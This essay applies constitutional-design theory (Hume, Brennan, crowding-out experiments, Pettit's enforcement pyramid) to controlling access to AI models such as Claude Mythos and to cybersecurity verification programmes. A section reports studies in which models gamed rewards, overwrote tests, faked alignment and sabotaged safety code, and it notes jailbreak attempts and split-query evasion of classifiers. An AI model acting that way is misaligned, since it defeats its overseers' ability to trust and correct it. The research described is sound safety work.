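One reply, from Hume, is that rival knaves can restrain each other without anyone virtuous above them. Vermeule similarly argues that because nobody outside a society can enforce its constitution, the constitution lasts only if some people inside the society gain by upholding it. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, reviews a general theory of this kind by Hurwicz, in which enforcing an institution is itself part of a larger game. The problem of drafting remains, because real drafters, as Kornhauser notes, know what positions they will hold, unlike those in Buchanan's theory. For example, the small states and the slave states both had an interest in, and obtained, a second chamber of Congress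 in which seats did not depend on population.

A limit on what an agent is able to do is closer to Buchanan's muzzle than a legal rule is. An agent with no network connection cannot send files to anyone, and this limit doesn't depend on a judge having the courage to enforce it. But someone still decides whether to connect the agent, so we have to ask whether that person can be trusted.

Brennan gives the most detailed reply, which corrects his own earlier work. He calls the method of the 1985 chapter "unduly restrictive" and agrees with Hamilton that it is an error to suppose everyone is venal. He then asks whether guardians can be useful when some of them are corrupt and nobody can tell which ones.

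In his model, one person decides whether to trust another. If she doesn't, both get nothing. If she trusts him and he keeps his promise, both get 2. If he breaks it, he gets 3 and she loses 1. Without courts, she will trust a stranger only if more than a third of people are honest. Cheats do better than honest people wherever people trust each other, so the honest share falls until trust collapses.

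Brennan then adds judges drawn at random from the same population as everyone else. An honest judge makes the cheat hand over what he promised his victim, which leaves her with 2 and him with nothing. A corrupt judge decides at random and takes money from both of them. If a corrupt judge can take 3.5 from her, she will sue as long as more than 40% of judges are honest. If he can take 8.5, more than 70% must be honest. Above the threshold, a would-be cheat expects her to sue and keeps his promise, so no case ever reaches court. A right of appeal helps lower the threshold, because a corrupt judge who takes too much will provoke an appeal and lose his gains. Brennan estimates that this limits him to perhaps a third of what there is to take.

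So the guardians can do their job even though many are knaves and nobody guards them, provided that enough are honest. Brennan admits two weaknesses in this scheme. He assumes that judges are as honest on the bench as in their private dealings, although the bench offers larger temptations. The scheme also requires judges to wait until one of the parties brings a case, and he concedes that enforcing this may again raise the question of who guards the guardians. He responds that some institutions require less virtue than others, and that virtue can be worth economising on without being infinitely scarce.

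## Day-care fines in Haifa and the case against rules for knaves

Brennan's scheme works only while enough people are honest, so a rule that made people less honest could undermine it. Critics of the knave principle say that rules written for knaves do make people less honest. They most often cite evidence from a group of day-care centres in Haifa, Israel.

### The fine

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres for 20 weeks in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m. The parents' contract did not mention lateness, and when a parent was late a teacher had to wait with the child. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four changed nothing. At the start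 of the seventeenth week, the six centres cancelled the fine without giving a reason.

The ten-shekel fine was worth about $2.70. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels, a parking fine was 75, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 an hour. Parents rarely came later than half past four, so a late parent paid about what a babysitter would have charged for the same half-hour, or a little more. The money went to the owner of the centre, not to the teacher who stayed behind.

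The weekly counts that Gneezy and Rustichini published for each centre give these averages:

| Period | Late arrivals per week, six centres with the fine | Late arrivals per week, four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, fine cancelled | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pickups in the six centres more than doubled over several weeks and stayed high after the fine ended. Each centre had about 34 children, so late pickups rose from roughly one in 21 to one in nine, and most parents still came on time.

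### Two explanations of the same numbers

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations, and they conclude that their data cannot rule out either.

The first explanation does not require moral motives. Parents did not know how an owner would react to repeated lateness. A severe owner might expel the child, while a mild one would at most charge a fee. Selfish parents therefore kept their lateness just low enough to avoid provoking her. From the fine, they inferred that this owner was mild and that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. They tested this over a few weeks, found that nothing else followed, and came late more often. Cancelling the fine did not make the owner seem less mild, so they had no reason to return to their old habits.

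The other explanation is that the fine changed which social norm parents applied. Before the fine, they saw the waiting teacher as doing them a kindness that they should not exploit. The fine turned her time into a service with a price, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they want. This explains why late pickups rose, but not why they stayed frequent after week 16, when the teacher's time was free again. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and they admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

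They support the second explanation with another of their experiments. They paid everyone 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test and offered some groups extra money for each correct answer. The group offered a tenth of a shekel per answer did worse than the group that heard nothing about extra pay, which suggests that mentioning extra pay had changed how people saw the task.

Only the second of the two explanations, in which a rule for knaves displaced a decent motive, counts against the knave principle. If the first is right, the parents were knaves all along, and the centres were wrong to replace a vague threat with a small, certain charge. A designer who followed Hume would have set a higher fine. The Haifa study is therefore weaker evidence for crowding out than its fame suggests.

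### Fines that worked

A nearly identical policy in a French town had the opposite result. In January 2013, Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began charging parents who collected their children late from any of its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pickups fell by nearly 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013.

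They point to three differences from Haifa. The town consulted staff and parents before acting, and some parents sat on the working group. It explained the penalty by the trouble lateness caused the staff rather than the cost, which was only about €9,000 a year. The charge rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town would exclude a child only as a last resort.

All three changed together, so nobody can separate their effects. The town also had no comparison group, and it started from a much lower rate of lateness, about 0.6% of pickups. But the design of the penalty addresses both explanations of the Haifa result. Parents knew that something worse than the charge could follow, and they had heard a reason to be punctual that had nothing to do with money.

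In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) described the Haifa day-care situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. Respondents expected to be late less often once there was a fine, and they went back to their earlier answers when it was removed. The survey also did not find the change in moral attitudes that the norm explanation predicts. It shows that the Haifa effect is not easy to reproduce, but it does not overturn a field experiment, because people may misjudge how they would act at the end of a long working day.

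### The hidden costs of control

A laboratory experiment isolates the effect of distrust better than the day-care studies do. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) paired people anonymously as an employer and a worker. The worker had 120 points and could give up any number of them. The employer received two points for each one given up. A purely selfish worker would give up nothing. Before the worker chose, the employer could either leave the decision open or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the game.

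Most workers gave less when the employer imposed the minimum. If they were knaves, imposing it would always benefit the employer, because it would raise the gift from zero to the minimum. With a minimum of 5, workers gave about 12 points on average under control and about 25 when left free. With a minimum of 10, the averages were about 17 and 23. With a minimum of 20, they were about 25 and 27, so the employer lost very little by imposing it. Most of the workers who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

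Workers could not give less than the minimum, so it stopped the most selfish from giving nothing. But the others, who had been giving well above the minimum, now gave less. Control therefore did the most harm when it was weak, because a low minimum insulted everyone and secured almost nothing. The insult was also unusually personal in this game, because each employer chose whether to control one particular worker. When later experimenters made the minimum bind both parties, the drop in giving disappeared.

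A rule that applies to everyone, including the people who wrote it, may therefore cause less resentment than one aimed at a single holder. Madison wanted this kind of rule for the House of Representatives, whose members would live under the laws they made, but he had a different reason.

### Frey's warning and Bowles's explanation

In *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues* (1997), the Swiss economist Bruno Frey applied the idea of crowding out to constitutions. He argued that laws which express distrust of citizens and politicians can destroy their good will towards the state. In his view, a constitution still has to be strict enough to deter people who would exploit it, but it should convey trust in everyone else.

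Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) use this argument against the convex-loss case for assuming the worst, which they say overlooks the effect of strict rules on civic virtue. The break-even calculation can include this effect. In the earlier example, a restriction caused a loss of 5 units and prevented a loss of 1,000 from a knave, so it was worthwhile if the chance of abuse was above 0.5%. Suppose that each honest holder also does useful things that no rule requires, worth 50 units, and that a fifth of them stop because the restriction offends them. This adds 10 units to the loss per honest holder and raises the break-even chance to about 1.5%, so the restriction is no longer worthwhile if the chance of abuse is 1%.

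In this version, crowding out is one more drawback, which can be large or small. The argument for precaution would fail outright only if the restriction turned honest holders into knaves who could still do the harm it was meant to prevent. A fine can have that effect, but a working limit on ability is much less likely to, because a clerk who resents not having a key to the vault still can't open it.

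Economists had usually assumed that incentives and moral motives add up, so that a fine gives a conscientious person one more reason to behave well. In *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, Bowles (2008) calls this assumption "separability". He reviewed 41 experiments, most of them played anonymously for real money, and found that it commonly fails. Incentives weakened moral motives in most of the experiments and strengthened them in a few.

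Bowles describes four ways in which this happens:

- An incentive can frame a situation as one where self-interest is appropriate, as the fine may have done in Haifa.
- Living under incentives can change what people want in the long run, because they copy whoever does well under the rules.
- People who enjoy a task for its own sake may feel less in charge of it once someone pays or controls them.
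- An incentive also carries information about the person who imposes it, including whether he expects the worst.

His clearest example of framing comes from rural Colombia, where the economist Juan Camilo Cárdenas and two colleagues worked with villagers who lived off a forest. Each villager chose privately how many months to spend exploiting an imaginary forest shared with others. In the first eight rounds, they chose about three months less than would have earned them the most, about half the reduction that would have been best for the group. The researchers then let some groups talk between rounds but not make binding promises, and those villagers held back by four months or more. Other groups could not talk but faced an official limit, inspections and fines. They stayed close to the limit for two rounds and then moved away from it, and in the last three rounds their choices were almost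 entirely selfish.

The fines in Colombia were too low to make obeying the limit profitable, so a knave would have broken it too. But people who had restrained themselves without any fine also stopped doing so. A higher fine might have enforced the limit on everyone, but the village would then have depended on inspections for restraint it had partly been getting without them.

Bowles's review also describes an experiment in which Josef Falkinger and colleagues used an incentive that was very effective at getting people to contribute to a common fund. Once it was removed, the same people contributed 26% less than people who had never had it. A designer who plans to start with strict rules and relax them later can't assume that people will then behave as if the rules had never existed.

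### When incentives strengthen good motives

Incentives do not always have this effect. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed fifty experiments in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* and found that incentives and social motives reinforced each other in some of them. Economists call this *crowding in*, and it appeared less often than crowding out. Frey also found evidence of both in his survey of the field.

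*The Devil Is in the Details* (Kranton, 2019) reviews Bowles's book *The Moral Economy*, which gathers this evidence and proposes that governments combine incentives with moral messages. The book's main example of success is the small tax that Ireland placed on plastic bags in 2002. Bag use fell by 94% within two weeks, far more than one would expect from the size of the tax. But we can't tell from this figure alone how much of the fall was due to moral motives and how much to the nuisance of paying for something that used to be free.

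Kranton accepts the main argument and recommends the book to every economist, but she has doubts about how to use it. Most of the research shows that incentives produced a worse result, while the mechanism "remains largely hidden". Besides Haifa, she notes rival explanations for Richard Titmuss's claim that paying blood donors reduces donation. She also finds that the book gives lawmakers little guidance on which incentives will backfire, since that depends on local norms and on how people understand the payment. She advises studying each setting closely before designing the policy.

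Trading in markets may even make people fairer. Bowles and his colleagues ran bargaining experiments in 15 small societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers. People from the societies that traded more made more generous offers to strangers and were more willing to reject an unfair share, even though rejecting it left them with nothing. Bowles suggests that trade rewards people who deal fairly, so others imitate them. If so, self-interest and decency can grow under the same rules, a possibility Hume's critics tend to overlook.

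Weak penalties and personal displays of distrust can reduce voluntary good conduct, sometimes enough to outweigh their benefits. Strong penalties often work, and a penalty that people regard as fair may work better still. These findings support a narrower claim than "a constitution for knaves produces knaves". None of the experiments involved officeholders under a constitution, where the stakes are higher and the effects might take decades to appear.

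### Pettit's order of safeguards

The philosopher Philip Pettit tried to keep the protection that rules for knaves give without insulting people. Tena-Sánchez (2011) describes Pettit's proposal in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design which Promote Compliance*. Pettit calls a rule *deviant-centred* if it is designed for the worst person it might govern. He prefers *complier-centred* rules, which are designed for people who are generally willing to cooperate but could be corrupted.

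Pettit's objection to deviant-centred rules starts from how ordinary people make decisions. A library reader does not weigh her chances of stealing a book and getting away with it, because she does not consider theft at all. A large penalty or reward can make her start considering it. Pettit also describes a worker who has to watch the clock because lateness carries a heavy penalty. The worker loses heart and learns a lot about when he is not being watched. Heavy penalties can also signal that other people are cheating, which weakens everyone's reasons to comply.

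Pettit's alternative has three steps, and their order matters.

The designer considers screening before penalties. Lawyers in a trial can reject a juror who has an interest in the outcome. They don't have to accuse him of dishonesty, and once he is gone nobody needs to watch or threaten him. Screening can also apply to options instead of people. The designer can remove options or add them, for example by giving people a way to complain or by bringing expert advice to a court.

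The next step is to set sanctions for those who pass the screen. These should be moderate and should not imply that the people under them are wicked. Where possible, they should express confidence in people, to give them a good opinion to live up to. Publicity can do this, since an official who expects to explain his decisions has a reason to make good ones and need not feel accused.

The designer provides for the remaining knaves only after this. Pettit accepts that some people respond only to a heavy penalty, and that an institution without one may end up at their mercy. He wants the institution to keep the penalty in reserve so that it does not threaten anyone else.

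For this last step he borrows the *enforcement pyramid*, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite devised in 1992 for government regulation of business. At the broad base, the regulator deals with most firms by persuasion. A firm that does not respond gets a warning letter, then a civil penalty, then a criminal one. After that the regulator suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes it. The regulator moves up a level only after exhausting the one below. Ayres and Braithwaite call the final sanction the "benign big gun", because the regulator can speak softly when both sides know it can use that sanction.

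The pyramid deals with both explanations of the Haifa result. Parents who know that their child could lose the place over repeated lateness will not take a small fine as a sign that the owner is lenient. If they first hear a polite account of how lateness affects the teacher's evening, they also have a reason other than money to be punctual. Asnières had roughly this arrangement, as the town already used a reminder letter before it added graduated charges and possible exclusion.

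But the pyramid works only if the regulator deals with the holder repeatedly and can detect and survive the harm he does. A factory that exceeds its pollution limit will usually do so again, and the regulator can respond more severely each time. If a holder's first abuse is catastrophic, the harm is done before the regulator can move to the second level. A patient knave can also comply for years at the base and then take the one opportunity worth more to him than the licence. For permissions that carry these risks, the designer has to rely on Pettit's first step and on limits set before the holder starts.

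Pettit's steps also depend on one another. A designer who cannot screen out the impostors Brennan warned of has to rely more on sanctions. But heavy sanctions can discourage conscientious people from applying, which leaves a worse pool of applicants to screen.

### Whether AI models can be crowded out

The older evidence applies directly to the many holders of AI permissions who are people or companies. Researchers who must prove their identity before using a powerful model, or engineers who need approval to run an agent, can resent a rule as much as anyone in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment. Companies can too, and Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan found that a regulator who relies mainly on penalties may provoke them into sharing loopholes and lobbying against the rules.

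An AI model is a different case because it is unclear whether it has anything like the resentment and sense of lost autonomy that explain much of how people behaved in the experiments on control. A company has no good reason to give an agent wide access just to avoid offending it.

Two of Bowles's other mechanisms do not require feelings. A model's behaviour depends heavily on how its instructions frame a task, and training changes its dispositions more directly than experience changes a person's. The explanation of Haifa that assumes selfish parents could also apply to AI models. An agent that tries a forbidden action and gets only an error message has learned that there is no penalty for trying.

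### Training text about misbehaving AI

Researchers have tested part of this by changing the text used to train language models. That text usually includes many stories and essays about AI turning against people. A model trained on them might come to behave like the AI they describe, much as Pettit's workers might come to behave as badly as others expect them to.

In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic wrote two sets of artificial documents about *reward hacking*, getting a high score in training by cheating instead of doing the task. One set claimed that Anthropic's Claude models tend to do this, and the other claimed that they do not. Neither set contained examples of a model cheating. Models trained on the first set flattered users more and reasoned more deceptively, and in a few cases they overwrote the code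 meant to test their work. Further training of the kind developers give models before release removed the most serious behaviour.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues varied the amount of text about good and bad AI in the earliest stage of training. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in test scenarios, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them. The researchers wrote the extra documents for the experiment and mainly measured what models chose in short written scenarios, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a large model working as an agent.

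In another experiment, Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues changed how cheating was described to a model but did not stop it from cheating (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). They gave the model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat. At about the same point, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

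They then repeated the training but changed one line of the instructions to permit cheating in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. A model that cheats against instructions probably also learns to be the kind of model that breaks rules, whereas one that cheats with permission learns something narrower. Researchers call the technique *inoculation prompting*.

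The result looks like the reverse of Haifa, where treating lateness as something parents could buy may have increased it. In Anthropic's experiment, permission greatly reduced the other misconduct that came with cheating but barely changed the cheating itself, so the technique does little for a designer whose main worry is the cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues also chose vulnerable tasks and told the model how to exploit them. Their figures therefore show how misconduct spreads once a model has learned to cheat, not how often ordinary training produces it.

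### Training text and access rules

These experiments give some support for extending Frey's warning to AI. Descriptions of AI as untrustworthy can make a model less trustworthy, and the way an instruction describes a bad act can affect how far the bad behavior spreads. But the experiments alone don't show that developers should avoid treating their models as knaves and so grant them more access.

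That conclusion does not follow, because all three experiments changed the text a model learned from, not what it could access. A rule that keeps an agent off the internet is a setting on a computer. It doesn't alter the model's dispositions unless the model reads about it and then trains on what it read or on its own reactions. This could happen, since developers do train models on records of earlier work, and those records may include many blocked connections. Even then, the training may or may not make the model behave worse.

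To test how a restriction and the reason given for it affect a model's conduct, researchers would have to give copies of the model the same tasks, restrict only some of the copies, and tell some of those that the restriction is routine and others that it exists because nobody trusts them. They would then measure conduct that the restriction does not cover, as Falk and Kosfeld measured what workers gave above the minimum. Repeating the experiment after training the model on records from the first round would show whether any effect lasts.

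Developers can limit access before they know the answer, because they can choose the restriction and its description separately. A company can cut an agent's network connection and truthfully tell it that every agent doing this kind of work runs without one. If the description matters, the company can change it with almost no effort and keep the connection cut.

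## Claude Mythos and access by verified identity

A developer that limits what a model can reach must also decide who may use the model, and in that decision the possible knave is the user. Anthropic faced this decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. A bank's security team and a gang of thieves could send it identical requests, so Anthropic could not tell them apart by the wording alone.

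### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. In a few weeks, its staff had used the model to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another had been in a video program for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

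Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay.

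Anthropic screened for partners that a check by interest already restrained, so the choice did not depend only on their good character. These organisations sell or maintain the software in question and would lose a great deal if someone caught them attacking it. A few dozen grants could also protect a very large number of people, because when the maker of a browser fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer.

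Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reports that Anthropic soon added about 150 organisations to the programme's original 50 or so, each of which had to meet its security criteria. By then partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

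### What the model added

How much harm the worst user could have done depends on how far Mythos Preview improved on the tools attackers already had. The research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in June. Its report, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separates two steps that an attacker needs, finding a flaw and *exploit development*, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

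Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports separate tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. It also calls the model a step up, with the clearest gains in simulated attacks that have many stages.

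The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic was giving away a lot of usage at the time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for the search. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

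Mythos Preview was clearly ahead at turning flaws into attacks, so restricting access to keep it from criminals had some value. Defenders outside Glasswing could still search their code with public models, which in Epoch AI's view were already very good at finding flaws. But without Mythos Preview, these defenders were less able to confirm that a flaw was real by building a working exploit. They also missed out on a model that Epoch AI credits with raising fewer false alarms and being better at identifying which flaws to fix first.

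### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. For Fable 5, separate AI systems called *classifiers* look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic informs the user. In early use this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

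The classifier prevents members of the public from getting Fable 5's help with an attack, whatever their intentions or claims about themselves. But the model behind the filter still has the skill, so this limit on ability is less secure than withholding a key from a clerk. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that makes a model respond as if it had no safeguards. They found none, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

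Anthropic thinks it probably cannot prevent every such method, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch the user before they succeed. This requires records, so it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly because some attacks are spread over many requests and are visible only when those requests are viewed together.

This caution also restricted honest users. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to catch too much, and at launch most questions about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model, even though Anthropic's own scientists had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that some legitimate security work would be diverted too.

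An answer from a weaker model is better than a refusal. In the break-even calculation, a restriction that burdens users less is worth imposing at a lower chance of abuse, so falling back to a weaker model made it easier to justify filtering everyone's requests because of a few users.

### Wybitul's proposal

A classifier can judge what a user asks but not why. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. A developer who has only the text must either refuse the researcher or help the other person. Asking users for their reasons does not solve this, because anyone can lie. An attacker can also split a forbidden question into several that look harmless.

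Wybitul proposes that developers check credentials as well as content. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk and decide which credential each requires. In an example from biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing methods require an identity check, and the question about viral proteins requires a biosafety certificate. As the model produces an answer, a classifier identifies its category, and the system checks whether the user has the matching credential. If not, it refuses and tells the user which credential would unlock the answer. In borderline cases, it may answer but keep a fuller record.

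Users without credentials therefore get no sensitive answers by default, which an earlier version of Wybitul's paper presents as an application of least privilege.

According to Wybitul, the scheme can be a pure gain if developers ask for proof only where they would otherwise refuse. Honest users then lose no access, and some get answers they could not get before. But the effect on safety depends on how hard the proof is to fake, steal or buy, because a credential in the wrong hands gives access to answers that the developer used to refuse to everyone.

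Blocking attackers who split up their questions imposes a greater burden, because the developer has to require a check for some answers that are now open. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The average burden would be small, but it would fall mostly on biologists who often ask such questions.

A certificate also proves only that its holder is trained, so a qualified virologist who intended harm would pass. The scheme keeps out people who can't obtain the credential. For everyone else it relies on deterrence, since the records connect each request to a name.

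### How the tiers work

Anthropic and OpenAI now run such schemes for security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since 6 October, and members of Project Glasswing are moving into the highest.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
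| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants begin by proving who they are. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for evidence that the applicant does red-teaming work, such as a professional accreditation. The US government helps Anthropic review applications for Specialized Access.

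Applicants must also state a purpose. Approval covers security work on the organisation's own systems, and a firm that wants to use the model for clients has to apply again for each service. Anthropic relaxes its cybersecurity filters for approved applicants as far as their tier allows. The biology filters stay on, and every tier forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic keeps records of use, with a few exemptions, and can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies.

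The identity check and the records affect the user's motives, because a user Anthropic can identify has something to lose. The stated purpose is only a promise, and a model can't easily verify that the tester owns the system under test. The filters and the caps on numbers limit what the user can do. Withdrawing access resembles the frequent elections that Madison relied on, except that Anthropic can do it at any time. Withdrawal can prevent further misuse, but it can't take back an exploit that the user has already saved.

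OpenAI was more open at first. In April, when Anthropic was admitting only about 40 organisations beyond its launch partners, OpenAI was adding tiers to a programme for verified users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In May, OpenAI still blocked approved defenders from using its models to steal login details or attack other people's systems, among other things, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

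In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. The specialised model, available only in Red, completed 95%, so nearly all of the added danger came with the second approval.

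Independent researchers who want fewer refusals from a current model may now do better with Anthropic, which at first excluded them. OpenAI now applies its standard safeguards to Blue users of its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and individuals cannot apply for Red. Anthropic lets approved individuals use Claude Mythos 5.2, though only with the filters of the lowest tier.

OpenAI's programme also has a feature that follows least privilege closely. Approval alone does not reduce refusals. An administrator has to enable the reduction for particular people or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must then switch it on. An approved analyst therefore doesn't have permission to develop exploits while writing an ordinary report.

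### When a thief takes over approved access

These programmes choose who may hold a permission, which is the first step in Pettit's order of safeguards. But an honest holder's access can still be dangerous if someone else takes it over.

A bank could win approval to use a model for security work and connect it to its internal systems as a tool. Some months later, thieves could break into the bank's network, take control of the tool and use it to help steal customers' money.

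A developer who checks the bank's identity and purpose will find a real company with a legitimate use for AI. The thieves do not have to pass this check, because they take over a tool that already has its permissions. The developer cannot learn from this check who will be giving the tool instructions six months later.

The danger grows with the number of defenders admitted, because each one gives thieves another place to try. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance per year of having its access stolen. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 200, it is about 87%. The 1% is invented, and real organisations differ, but the calculation does not assume that any of them is dishonest.

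Hume worried that nobody could be sure who would hold an office next. A hijacker raises the same worry, because he takes over access that nobody chose to give him. Checks that rely on self-interest do little to stop him. A thief who wants money is a knave in Hume's sense, but the threat of punishment will not restrain him if he works from a country that shelters him. The bank has a strong interest in protecting its customers' money, but its defences may still be inadequate.

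It is better to limit what the tool can do, whoever controls it. A company can let an AI tool read transaction records without letting it approve transfers. Anthropic's programme includes some safeguards of this type. Organisations in the two higher tiers must use phishing-resistant logins, control their outbound network connections and run background checks on staff. From 15 December, even the lowest tier will forbid long-lived access keys, which a thief could use for months. These rules guard against an approved organisation being compromised, without implying that it has done anything wrong.

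### Open weights and the worst user

All of these safeguards require the developer to keep control of the model. A developer gives up that control when it publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy. Nobody checks users' identities or keeps records, and the developer can't withdraw access. The only safeguards left are those the developer builds in before release, when it has to assume that the worst possible user will have the model.

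The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training. In Moonshot's test on real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

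The cut doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and a criminal who used the earlier model would still find the new one far more useful. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* helps explain why. The new model is Kimi K3 with much additional training in hundreds of fields. Exploiting a flaw draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a developer that makes a model better at programming will probably make it better at hacking too, even without training it on hacking. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model further and restore some of what the developer left out.

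Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. It reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so the cuts lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from above that level to below it. By this standard the release added little danger, because an attacker could already download a model that was better at hacking. But if every developer follows this standard, the least cautious one sets the level of hacking ability that the rest will allow.

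Open models also limit how long a restriction on closed models is useful. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the AI Security Institute has estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, and it calls their growing ability to hack a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer that holds back a model like Mythos Preview therefore gives defenders months to repair software. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it warned that cheap models with strong hacking skills were "around the corner".

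### The case for broad access

If attackers will have these abilities within a year, every defender who has to wait for access loses part of the time that the restriction was meant to gain. OpenAI made this argument in August for giving its best models to "trusted defenders everywhere". Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders were by then getting frequent refusals from the leading models. Three security organisations, in a joint report quoted by CyberScoop, expect attackers to overwhelm defenders in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

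Glasswing helped the makers of widely used software first. That works for a flaw in a browser, which one company can fix for everyone, but it does less for a hospital with badly configured machines or old software that its supplier no longer maintains. The hospital needs someone to test its own network, and the firms that small organisations hire are often small too. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or a similar credential can get Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers, which excludes new firms and competent people working alone.

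Anthropic has tried to reduce this burden with subsidies. It gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help volunteers secure their software. This helps people who have access but can't afford to use it much, though not those whose country issues no certificate that Anthropic recognises, a problem Wybitul also raises.

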